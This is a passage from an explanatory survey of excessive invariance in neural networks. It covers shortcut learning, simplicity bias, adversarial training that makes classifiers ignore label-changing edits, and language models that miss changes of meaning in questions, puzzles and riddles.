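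### Why the simplest feature tends to win

The cross-entropy argument explains why a network can stop at one feature, but not which feature it will learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. If most training photographs of cows include grass, for example, detecting grass is a good way to find cows. A network with this shortcut may miss a cow on a beach. It may also report animals that aren't there, as one network did when it labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Such a network could miss the removal of sheep from a photograph, a change people would consider decisive.

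Shortcuts are often simpler than the features people intend a network to use. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks prefer simpler features, using images that combined an MNIST digit with a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. The researchers trained four kinds of network on these images. Shuffling the photographs among the test images hardly changed the logits, while shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance. The networks had ignored the photographs almost completely, though one of the four kinds could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

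The digit was also the more reliable feature in that experiment, so a preference for it might have been reasonable. Shah and colleagues therefore constructed numerical data in which the simple feature was less reliable. A single threshold on this feature predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other features predicted it perfectly but needed six thresholds, because the two classes alternated along that feature's range. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it relied on it exclusively and reached about 95%. The preference for simplicity thus persisted when the simple feature was less reliable, and it reduced accuracy even on ordinary test data.

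*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how learning one feature can keep a model from learning another. With two classes, an example pushes its logit in the right direction with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. This strength is 0.5 at the start, when the model is guessing. Once a quickly learned feature has raised p to 0.993, the strength is 0.007, about a seventieth of what it was. The example still contains the slower feature, but the model now learns almost nothing about that feature from it. The paper lists excessive invariance among the consequences.

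In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network classifies points on a plane. When a straight line could barely separate the two classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. When the points were shifted slightly so that no straight line could separate them, it used both coordinates. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large logits, so that a single strong feature can't raise p so close to 1. With this penalty, the network used both coordinates even when one was enough. The paper also notes that if the dominant feature is still reliable in later use, starvation can help by making the network ignore weaker features that would lead it to fit accidents of the training data.

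Changing only the loss may not be enough. Shah and colleagues proved that a simple network prefers the simpler feature when trained with hinge loss, a common alternative to cross-entropy. A more radical change is to make the model account for the whole input. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained models to estimate how probable an input is under each label, then chose the label that made the input most probable. Such a model has to learn more than the shortcut because it must predict the whole input.

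Li and colleagues' most informative comparison used the same architecture with both ordinary and generative training to classify online comments as toxic or not. Accuracy on the worst group, meaning the kind of comment that a model classified least accurately, was 35.7% with ordinary training and 61.4% with generative training. This supports the view that the training objective contributes to the problem. However, overall accuracy was lower with generative training, at 79.8% compared with 91.4%. For images, Li and colleagues say that using their classifiers takes an impractical amount of computation.

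A network may compute a decisive feature but make too little use of it in its final answer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complex features can retain some influence when the simple ones predict the label only for certain subgroups. It also cites evidence that retraining just the last layer, on data from the intended setting, can recover the intended features. Such cases should be easier to repair than those where the network has lost the feature completely.

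### How much data would be enough?

More examples can make a model less likely to learn a simple shortcut that sometimes fails. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed because the rule predicts imperfectly.

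Suppose a shortcut rule has L = 100 and D = 0.5, the intended rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1, and a complicated rule based on details of the training environment has L = 10,000 and D = 0.

| Examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Complicated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600 bits** | 1,100 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,100 bits | **2,000 bits** | 10,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 50,100 bits | 11,000 bits | **10,000 bits** |

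As training data grows, it first favours the intended rule over the shortcut, then a complicated rule that may fail in a new environment. Marty and colleagues tested this on digit images with misleading colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated strongly with the theory's predictions (0.976). The theory treats the features as separate, but the networks shifted gradually between them.

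The formula also shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't fix the failure on shiftMNIST. The extra pixel is simple and never wrong during training, so its L is small and its D is zero. The digit's shape can't produce a shorter description at any N. The training set would need examples in which the pixel is missing or misleading.

### Training that removes a feature deliberately

In the cases above, training only fails to reward the use of a helpful feature, but data augmentation can penalise it. Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as crops, rotations or recoloured versions. In contrastive training, a form of the self-supervised learning described earlier, the network must match altered copies of the same photograph and tell them apart from other photographs. If the copies differ in colour, using colour makes them harder to match.

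Developers often train a network to ignore certain alterations to images before they know what the network will be used for. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the effect by adding rotation to the alterations used in training. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values to identify which of four orientations a photograph was in. Adding rotation lowered the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Object recognition accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%, so an ordinary object recognition test would have revealed little of the damage.

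Xiao and colleagues' remedy gives the network several sets of output values. One set is invariant to every alteration, and each of the others stays sensitive to one alteration. When rotation was among the alterations, this raised accuracy to 65.2% on the orientation task and kept it at 80.2% on object recognition. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (2023) instead makes the invariances adjustable, so developers can fit them to each later task without repeating the original training.

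Augmentation doesn't always erase the features it varies. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that developers who wanted complete invariance to colour could convert every image to greyscale, but they usually don't because later tasks, such as identifying birds, need colour. The paper concludes that invariance can't be the whole reason augmentation works. Xiao and colleagues' result also fits partial loss, since 43.3% is well above chance.

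### Do scale and pretraining help?

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) examined 194 models that match images with written descriptions. In one test, UrbanCars, models classify a vehicle as a city type or a country type. Each image shows the vehicle against a city or country background, beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. To do well on every combination, a model must recognise the vehicle even when the background and the object both suggest the wrong type.

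Larger models were generally more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. For accuracy on the worst UrbanCars combination, the correlation was only 0.05. When the researchers compared models that differed only in size, the larger model's accuracy was on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars combination. But the UrbanCars result rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, which suggests that size has no reliable effect rather than a harmful one. None of the models had more than 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the results don't cover much larger models.

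The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on the same measure. Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst combination, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two averages also include different model designs, although Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap to filtering alone.

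Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a broader dataset, can make the intended feature easier to learn than the shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested a ResNet-18 on photographs of cats and dogs in which the animals' colour was correlated with their species. A network trained from scratch relied more on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on species. However, ImageNet contains labelled cats and dogs, so this is weak evidence that pretraining would help with features the network hasn't already learned.

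Pretraining also doesn't prevent a model from learning new shortcuts later. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the three Tülu 3 language models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were trained on the same examples of good answers after pretraining. In those examples, certain features of a request happened to go with certain styles of answer. For instance, answers to requests containing "Write a Python function" left out the usual introductory sentence. All three models learned such patterns to a significant degree, and the smallest did so most consistently.

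## Does defending against small perturbations make a model more invariant?

Ordinary training allows a model to ignore decisive features, but adversarial training can require it to. For each training image x with label y, adversarial training works as follows:

1. Search within distance ε of x for the altered image that raises the model's loss most, typically by taking 10 to 40 small gradient steps.
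2. Adjust the model so that it gives the altered image the label y.
3. Move on to the next image and attack the updated model.

If a perturbation within ε changes the true label, the second step teaches the model a wrong answer. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem is how researchers measure distance, and that no choice of ε can fix it.

### Why no radius is right

A distance measure is aligned with the oracle if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. In symbols, whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

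dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

A distance measure is misaligned with human judgment if even one change that alters an image's label is smaller than one that preserves it. Counting changed pixels is misaligned in this way. Brightening the black background of a 3 by a barely visible amount might change 600 pixels without changing the digit, while changing 20 well-chosen pixels turns it into a 5. ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, has the same problem with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

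Suppose the 5 is the nearest image to the 3 that people would classify differently. Then no value of ε covers the harmless brightening without also covering the decisive change to a 5. If ε is below 20 pixels, training doesn't cover the brightened 3, and the model may misclassify it. If ε is 20 or more, training requires the model to classify the 5 as a 3.

A model that meets the requirement at too large a radius is certain to misclassify the 5. A small radius doesn't rule out an error on the brightened 3, but the model might still classify it correctly for other reasons.

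Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, one correctly labelled picture of each digit would be enough to classify any other picture of a digit. The new picture is always closer to the example of its own class than to the other nine, so the nearest example gives the right label. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define the distance between two images as 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't, and this distance is aligned.

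The proof concerns perfect alignment, so an imperfect measure could still be much better than counting pixels. But researchers would have to choose a radius for that measure, and one radius may not suit every image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

A more general theorem suggests that nearby label changes are unavoidable. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) shows that, however n-by-n images are sorted into classes, in all classes but one a small change can move nearly every image into a different class. The required change, measured by ℓ2 distance, grows no faster than √n, while the distance between two random images grows in proportion to n. Because the theorem covers any sorting rule, it should also apply to an idealised human labeller. For a person, however, the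 nearest image with a different label may be unrecognisable and so belong to the garbage class.

### Turning digits into other digits

To test the argument, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits without consulting any model. Their pixel-count attack on an 8, for example, works like this:

1. Take the training images of other digits and discard the least typical 20%.
2. Rotate, shift, stretch and slant the rest slightly, and find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Here it is a 3.
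3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a network that models digit images to pick the most convincing result.

The last two steps remove changes that don't help turn the 8 into a 3, which halves the number of altered pixels on average. Successful examples changed about 26 pixels. The simpler ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel as far towards a chosen digit of another class as ε allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor.

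Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Images given a new label |
|---|---|
| Pixel count, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

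The first figure may be slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues report that of 100 images, 55 got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 produced no consensus, which adds up to 107. The 2019 version, by Jacobsen and colleagues, has 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The 55 may instead count every image for which the most common answer was a new label.

The researchers next checked how often models agreed with people on the successful examples. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of one defence, and "PGD" is the usual form of adversarial training. An asterisk marks attacks that make larger changes than the defence was designed to withstand.

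| Model | Pixel-count examples | ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | ℓ∞ distance of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse (a pixel-count defence) | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| PGD, ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD, ℓ2 distance of 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

All the defended models did worse than the undefended one. However, the middle column is based on only about 21 images, and the result depends on which undefended model is used. In the 2019 version, the undefended model agreed with people on 54% of the pixel-count examples, slightly less than ABS or the ℓ∞ PGD model.

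Tramèr and colleagues also ran a second experiment, which is more convincing because they varied only the strength of the adversarial training. They trained networks of one design at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius increased, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less often, and the effect appeared even at radii below 0.1. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), Rauter, Nocker and colleagues confirmed the pattern with their own network. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.3 lowered its accuracy on the handmade digits from 80.0% to 57.9%.

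The harm also extends to larger perturbations than the protection does. A network trained at 0.2 was both too sensitive and too invariant at 0.3. It withstood only 6% of ordinary attacks there, and it was more vulnerable than an undefended network to invariance-based examples at 0.3 and beyond.

### A valid proof about the wrong label

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because a stronger search might find an attack that training missed. Certified defences rule this out by calculation. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) train a network so that they can compute limits on its outputs that hold for every image within ε of the original.

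For example, a classifier might label a two-pixel image A if the first pixel is brighter than the second. If the pixels are 1 and 0 and each can change by at most ε = 0.4, the first can fall no lower than 0.6 and the second can rise no higher than 0.4. The first therefore stays brighter by at least 0.2, so the label is always A. In a real network, the calculation carries such ranges through each layer and checks that the original label's score stays above all the others.

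Zhang and colleagues reported a verified error of 12.06% on MNIST at ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested a pretrained model from this work with a certified accuracy of 87%. On the 100 automated examples at that distance, including the failed ones, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 63% of these examples (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on only 12% of the 50 handmade examples.

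Even these figures overstate how well the model recognises changed digits. It changed its label on only four of the automated examples, so it can have recognised at most four of the roughly 37 digits that had changed. Nearly all of its agreement with people on these examples must come from failed attacks. The 12% on handmade examples equals the share of those attacks that failed, so the model may have missed every successful one.

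This is consistent with the certificate, which guarantees that for 87% of test images, every image within a distance of 0.4 receives the original label. But treating this figure as accuracy under attack is a mistake, because it assumes the original label is still correct for all of those nearby images.

### How can an over-robust model score so well?

A model that ignores decisive changes can still do well on ordinary test images if those images never include such changes.

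At ε = 0.4, the requirements for two training images conflict only if some third image lies within 0.4 of both. This happens when no pixel differs by more than 0.8 between the two. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, so two different digits almost always differ by more than that in at least one pixel. The altered digits lie in the gaps between the dataset's images, where a wrong answer is not penalized. At ε = 0.5 the gaps disappear, because a uniform grey image is then within 0.5 of every digit, and no classifier can give it two labels.

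This explains how a network can fit its training images, but not why its robustness carries over to new ones. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this generalization to overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset and withstand large changes but have little to do with what people look for. One example is the number of bright pixels. It is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but a fairly good one in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect it.

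They illustrate the idea with an artificial task. The true class z is either +1 or −1, and two features matter here:

- x₁ = z/2, so it is always +0.5 or −0.5. Its sign defines the true label.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise.

In the real world k is large, say 100, so x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time. In datasets x₂ matches the class more often, which the researchers represent by setting k = 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%.

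An attacker may change each feature by up to ε. The table compares a rule that uses only the sign of x₁ with one that uses only the sign of x₂, with both scored against the original labels. It leaves out the small share of labelling mistakes that the full model includes.

| Largest change allowed | Rule using x₁ | Rule using x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 95.5% |
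| 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |

For perturbations up to 0.4, adversarial training favours the correct rule. Beyond 0.5, an attacker can reverse the sign of x₁, so training favours x₂, even though reversing x₁ changes the true label. For instance, if an attacker moves x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49, the true class becomes −1. A rule based on x₂ still outputs +1 and gets a perfect robustness score, although it never agrees with the oracle on such attacks.

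The full task also has many weak features, which explain the opposite fault. Each is almost pure noise, but together they help predict the label. Tiny changes to all of them can mislead a model that relies on them.

### What happens inside the network

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared the internal values of ordinary and adversarially trained networks just before the final classification step. They adjusted one photograph until its internal values matched those of another. The result still looked much like the first photograph when they used an ordinary network, but came to resemble the second when they used an adversarially trained one. When they limited how far the first photograph could change, they could no longer closely match the adversarially trained network's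 values.

By this test, adversarial training makes a network *less* invariant to changes people see, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable.

Tramèr and colleagues reply that their result concerns the final answer, and only for changes of limited size. Both findings can be true because a decisive change to the input can alter a network's internal values without altering its answer. Adversarial training may therefore produce better internal features while making the last step keep the same answer when it should change. If so, some of the damage might be repairable without retraining the whole network.

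### Do photographs show the same effect?

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which models had achieved strong robustness. For photographs, researchers use much smaller radii than for MNIST, commonly 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10. The argument applies to photographs only if changes that small can alter the labels people give.

A model defended against small perturbations can still respond to changes that people consider decisive. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that kept the correct label on 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the model. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of these no longer clearly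 showed the original class. For 39% of the 727, the model and most of the human labellers chose the same new label, such as a different animal. These counts are rough because there were only three human labellers, all from the team.

On those images, the model's answer changed in response to a decisive change, and the benchmark counted the new answer as an error. This supports Tramèr and colleagues' premise that the standard radii for photographs are large enough to allow changes of label. It doesn't show that the model had become too invariant, because Bartoldson and colleagues examined only images on which the model no longer gave the original label. Any invariance-based examples would be among the other 7,371, on which it still gave that label.

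People can also notice some changes described as "imperceptible". *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which over 80% of observers could tell that an image had been altered at 8/255. This doesn't mean they saw a different object.

On larger photographs, robust models still seem too sensitive in at least some respects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks to design changes to photographs and showed people the results for a fifth of a second. With changes of ℓ2 size 30, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original category. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had little effect. But the robust networks were still more sensitive than people, who typically needed changes about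 twice as large to be misled equally often.

This is evidence that adversarial training has not already made such networks generally less sensitive than people. The training radius was 3, a tenth of the size of the changes that misled nearly everyone. But the researchers found each change by following a network's own sensitivities, so they probably missed changes that affect people and not the network.

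Searches for such changes have found them. Level Set Traversal, described earlier, found wide areas where robust networks' confidence stayed the same, but results were mixed on whether adversarial training had enlarged those areas. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) started from natural photographs and found images that differed substantially from them but activated a robust ResNet-50's class output just as strongly.

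In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) compared defended and undefended models. His attack makes a large change to an image while keeping the model confident in the original label. On CIFAR-10, at the largest distance, it succeeded every time against both an undefended network and an adversarially trained one that withstood 45% of ordinary attacks. In a pilot with five people, participants' accuracy fell to 8% on the most heavily altered images, and they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

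Adversarial training gave no protection against this attack. It is impossible to tell whether it made the network more vulnerable, because the attack already succeeded every time on the undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues' definition also excludes most of the images, because they belong in the garbage class. None of these studies repeats the digit experiment on photographs. Doing so would require images that people agree have changed class within the training radius, and models trained at several radii to test on them.

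### A loss of accuracy at larger radii

Models trained at larger radii provide indirect evidence. At 16/255, an altered frog can look partly like a deer, but adversarial training still teaches the model to answer "frog". Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, attribute a loss of accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to this conflict. When they doubled the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9% with standard adversarial training and from 80.5% to 75.3% with a variant called TRADES. The TRADES model even became less robust to attacks at 16/255.

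The conflict over labels is a plausible cause of lower accuracy, but a larger radius also makes the task harder in other ways. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that models trained at radii of 12/255 and 16/255 kept markedly fewer of the features that several classes share. Losing useful features could lower accuracy even if no altered image had changed class.

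In medical images, some of the features that models lose through adversarial training may be invisible to people. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found that adversarially trained models had lower test accuracy, with a slightly larger drop at a radius of 8/255 than at 4/255. Models trained only on the features that small perturbations can alter still scored well above chance. If the correct answer is a diagnosis rather than what an image looks like to a person, adversarial training can make a model ignore real evidence at very small radii.

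### Training on both kinds of example

The artificial task suggests a remedy. If developers know that certain features are irrelevant, they can vary those features during training so that a model can't rely on them. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting each digit slightly before adding the adversarial change. The resulting models agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

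Another option is to add invariance-based examples to the training set, but they need correct labels. Rauter and colleagues generated 500 altered digits with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and found that the labels it assigned were unreliable, so they asked ten people to label the images and used the most common answer. Tramèr and colleagues had also used human labels to evaluate models, so the unreliable labels don't affect their results.

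| Training | Ordinary digits | Sensitivity-based examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

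Training on one kind of example and then the other made the network lose much of what it had learned first. Training on both at once worked better but didn't remove the trade-off. The network was less robust to sensitivity-based examples than after adversarial training alone, and less accurate on invariance-based ones than after ordinary training. This network had the best overall score only if invariance-based examples made up between 43% and 90% of the attacks.

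Results also fluctuated during training. At one point the network reached 87% and 76% on the two kinds of attack, but choosing when to stop training based on test scores would exaggerate the benefit. The experiment used one small network and a few hundred altered digits, so it is more a demonstration than a method ready for general use.

Human labels would be expensive for larger datasets. Addepalli and colleagues avoid them by generating two kinds of altered image during training. To make images that should keep their label, they penalise changes with a large LPIPS distance, which is computed from a network's internal values and designed to match human judgements of similarity. For images that may have changed class, they train the model towards a blend of its predictions for the original and a more heavily altered version, so it is not required to keep the original label. They report better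 robustness than earlier methods at perturbation limits of both 8/255 and 16/255.

This method fits the theorem about aligned distances. LPIPS separated the two kinds of image well only when its underlying network was adversarially trained, so a better distance depended on a better recogniser. The method also uses the model's own answer in place of a person's, so if the model already ignores a decisive change, its answer can't correct the mistake.

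Another approach does not limit changes to a radius. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training against a model of natural variation, which could change the weather in a street scene without changing the road sign. If the variation model is accurate, every altered image keeps its label, however many pixels change. However, developers have to know in advance which variations matter, and the training guarantees nothing about any others.

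## Do language models miss changes of meaning in what they read?

Text has no close equivalent of the small pixel changes described in the last section, so researchers choose edits for their effect on meaning. In early tests, they deleted words or swapped names in questions about a short passage. More recently, they have altered famous puzzles, exam questions and patients' symptoms.

### Deleting words while the answer stays the same

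Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a method called input reduction. They repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to the model's answer, for as long as the answer stayed the same. The importance of a word is the confidence that the model loses without it:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here x is the input, y is the model's original answer, and f is the probability the model assigns to y. If that probability is 0.80 for the full question and 0.79 without the word "the", the importance of "the" is 0.01.

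According to one passage, Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose to 0.91.

The researchers got similar results on two other tasks: judging whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and answering questions about pictures. The average length of the reduced inputs ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 words across the three tasks.

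Feng and colleagues tested whether those few words were enough for people, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers saw the originals and another saw the reduced versions. People's scores fell from 81% to 32% on the passages and from 76% to 41% on the pictures. On sentences that contradicted each other, scores fell only from 76% to 61%, so people could often still pick the right label, either from the remaining words or by guessing.

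A question reduced to the single word "did" has no right answer, so it belongs in the garbage class. The early deletions are better evidence that models miss changes of meaning. In one example, the passage said where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The method deleted "Broncos" first. A reader could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model still named the Broncos' practice site with about the same confidence.

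The final reduced question also doesn't prove that the model ignored all the deleted words when it read the full question, because each deletion can change how important the remaining words are. In another example, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next.

### Searching for a different question with the same answer

Welbl and colleagues, who replaced Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer in the example described earlier, wanted altered questions that people could still read. They tested BERT Large, a language model trained for this experiment on passages with questions, some of them unanswerable. Their search works as follows:

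1. Give the model a passage and a question, and record its answer and the probability P of that answer.
2. Replace a name in the question with another of the same kind, such as one country with another. Try up to 256 replacements, chosen at random from a collection of about 5,000 per kind.
3. If an altered question gives the original answer a probability higher than P, stop and count a success.
4. Otherwise, keep the five altered questions with the highest probabilities and make another replacement in each. Continue for up to six rounds.

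The rule in step 3 is stricter than the definition of excessive invariance, but the search still succeeded on 54.7% of the questions the model had answered.

Some successes were not real mistakes, because the altered question was ungrammatical, incoherent or still had the same correct answer. The researchers inspected 100 successes and judged 84% valid, which suggests a true rate of about 46%. Replacing ordinary words, such as "patronized" with "betrayed", succeeded on up to 95% of questions, but only 51% of the inspected successes were valid.

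These rates don't show how often the model misreads ordinary questions. The search can try up to 7,680 alterations of one question, and only one has to work. Replacing the question with a different one chosen at random usually does change the model's answer.

Most of the questions that caused trouble for a second model, RoBERTa, also caused trouble for BERT. The search succeeded on 34.5% of questions for RoBERTa, and BERT was vulnerable on 90.7% of those. But when the researchers gave BERT the exact altered questions that had fooled RoBERTa, only 17.5% met the search's standard for success. Like the metamers described earlier, the individual examples were mostly specific to one model.

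### Small words that reverse an answer

Some edits leave a question answerable but change the correct answer. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) used questions such as which of two films came out earlier, then replaced "earlier" with "later". A model that picks a film without using the comparison word will get at most one of the two versions right. Among five models of the BERT family, the larger ones were more likely to rely on the relevant words. Even these had trouble with unfamiliar cases, which suggests they had learned particular words rather than the general idea of comparison. In a broader test, *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2021) found that 12 kinds of reading model consistently struggled with passages whose meaning had changed.

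Negation still caused difficulty for some small systems in late 2026. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes classifiers that choose an answer from the internal values of a language model without training it further. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 34.9% on questions containing words such as "except", "not" or "least", compared with 48.7% on the rest. Every classifier in the study had a gap of 5 to 14 points.

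One possible reason is that a model represents a question about what is *not* true of a disease in almost the same way as a general question about the disease, so it picks the true statement as the best match. The researchers did not test this. The negated questions may also have been harder for other reasons, because the researchers compared them with different questions rather than with non-negated versions of the same ones.

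Classifiers of the BERT generation often gave the same answer even after researchers shuffled the words of a sentence. Researchers have also constructed "semantic collisions", texts unrelated to a query that a model scores as closely related to it. This resembles the attack in which researchers adjusted one photograph until a model produced the same logits for it as for another.

### Famous puzzles made easy

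Large language models have read many well-known puzzles along with their solutions. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 such puzzles to make each answer obvious.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and the proof takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon.

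All ten models the researchers tested did worse on the easy versions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. The drop was smaller for two of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 59.8% for o1 and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3. The researchers intended the new answers to be obvious to anyone, but they didn't compare the models with people.

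To test whether the models could solve even the easy versions, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of them with a different setting but the same logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
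| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better in the new setting, so resemblance to the famous puzzle was part of the problem, though not always all of it. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, but o1 regained only 9 of its 27. o3 hadn't lost any points on these 64 puzzles.

Of o1's solutions to the 97 easy puzzles, 38 included steps or assumptions that belonged to the original puzzle, and 22 of those 38 were wrong answers that repeated the original solution almost exactly. Scoring only the final answer can miss these traces of the original. On the chameleon puzzle, for example, o1 correctly answered yes, but it argued that the proof of impossibility no longer applied and never described the simple pairing that settles the question.

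### Riddles, and how people compare

The riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, in which the cowboy leaves on Monday, tested newer models. Their average drop on the edited riddles conceals large differences between them:

| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
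| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The researchers also measured how well each model had memorised the riddles by giving it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking for the rest. For each standard deviation increase in recall of a riddle, the odds of a correct answer were 43% higher on the original and 24% lower on the edited version.

But a model that has memorised a riddle does not always repeat its answer when the riddle is edited. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but one lost 69 points on the edited versions and the other lost 7.

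The 100 people in the study did the opposite, often missing the trick in the original riddles but answering the edited ones sensibly. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say that the horse is called Friday. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles as well as the models do.

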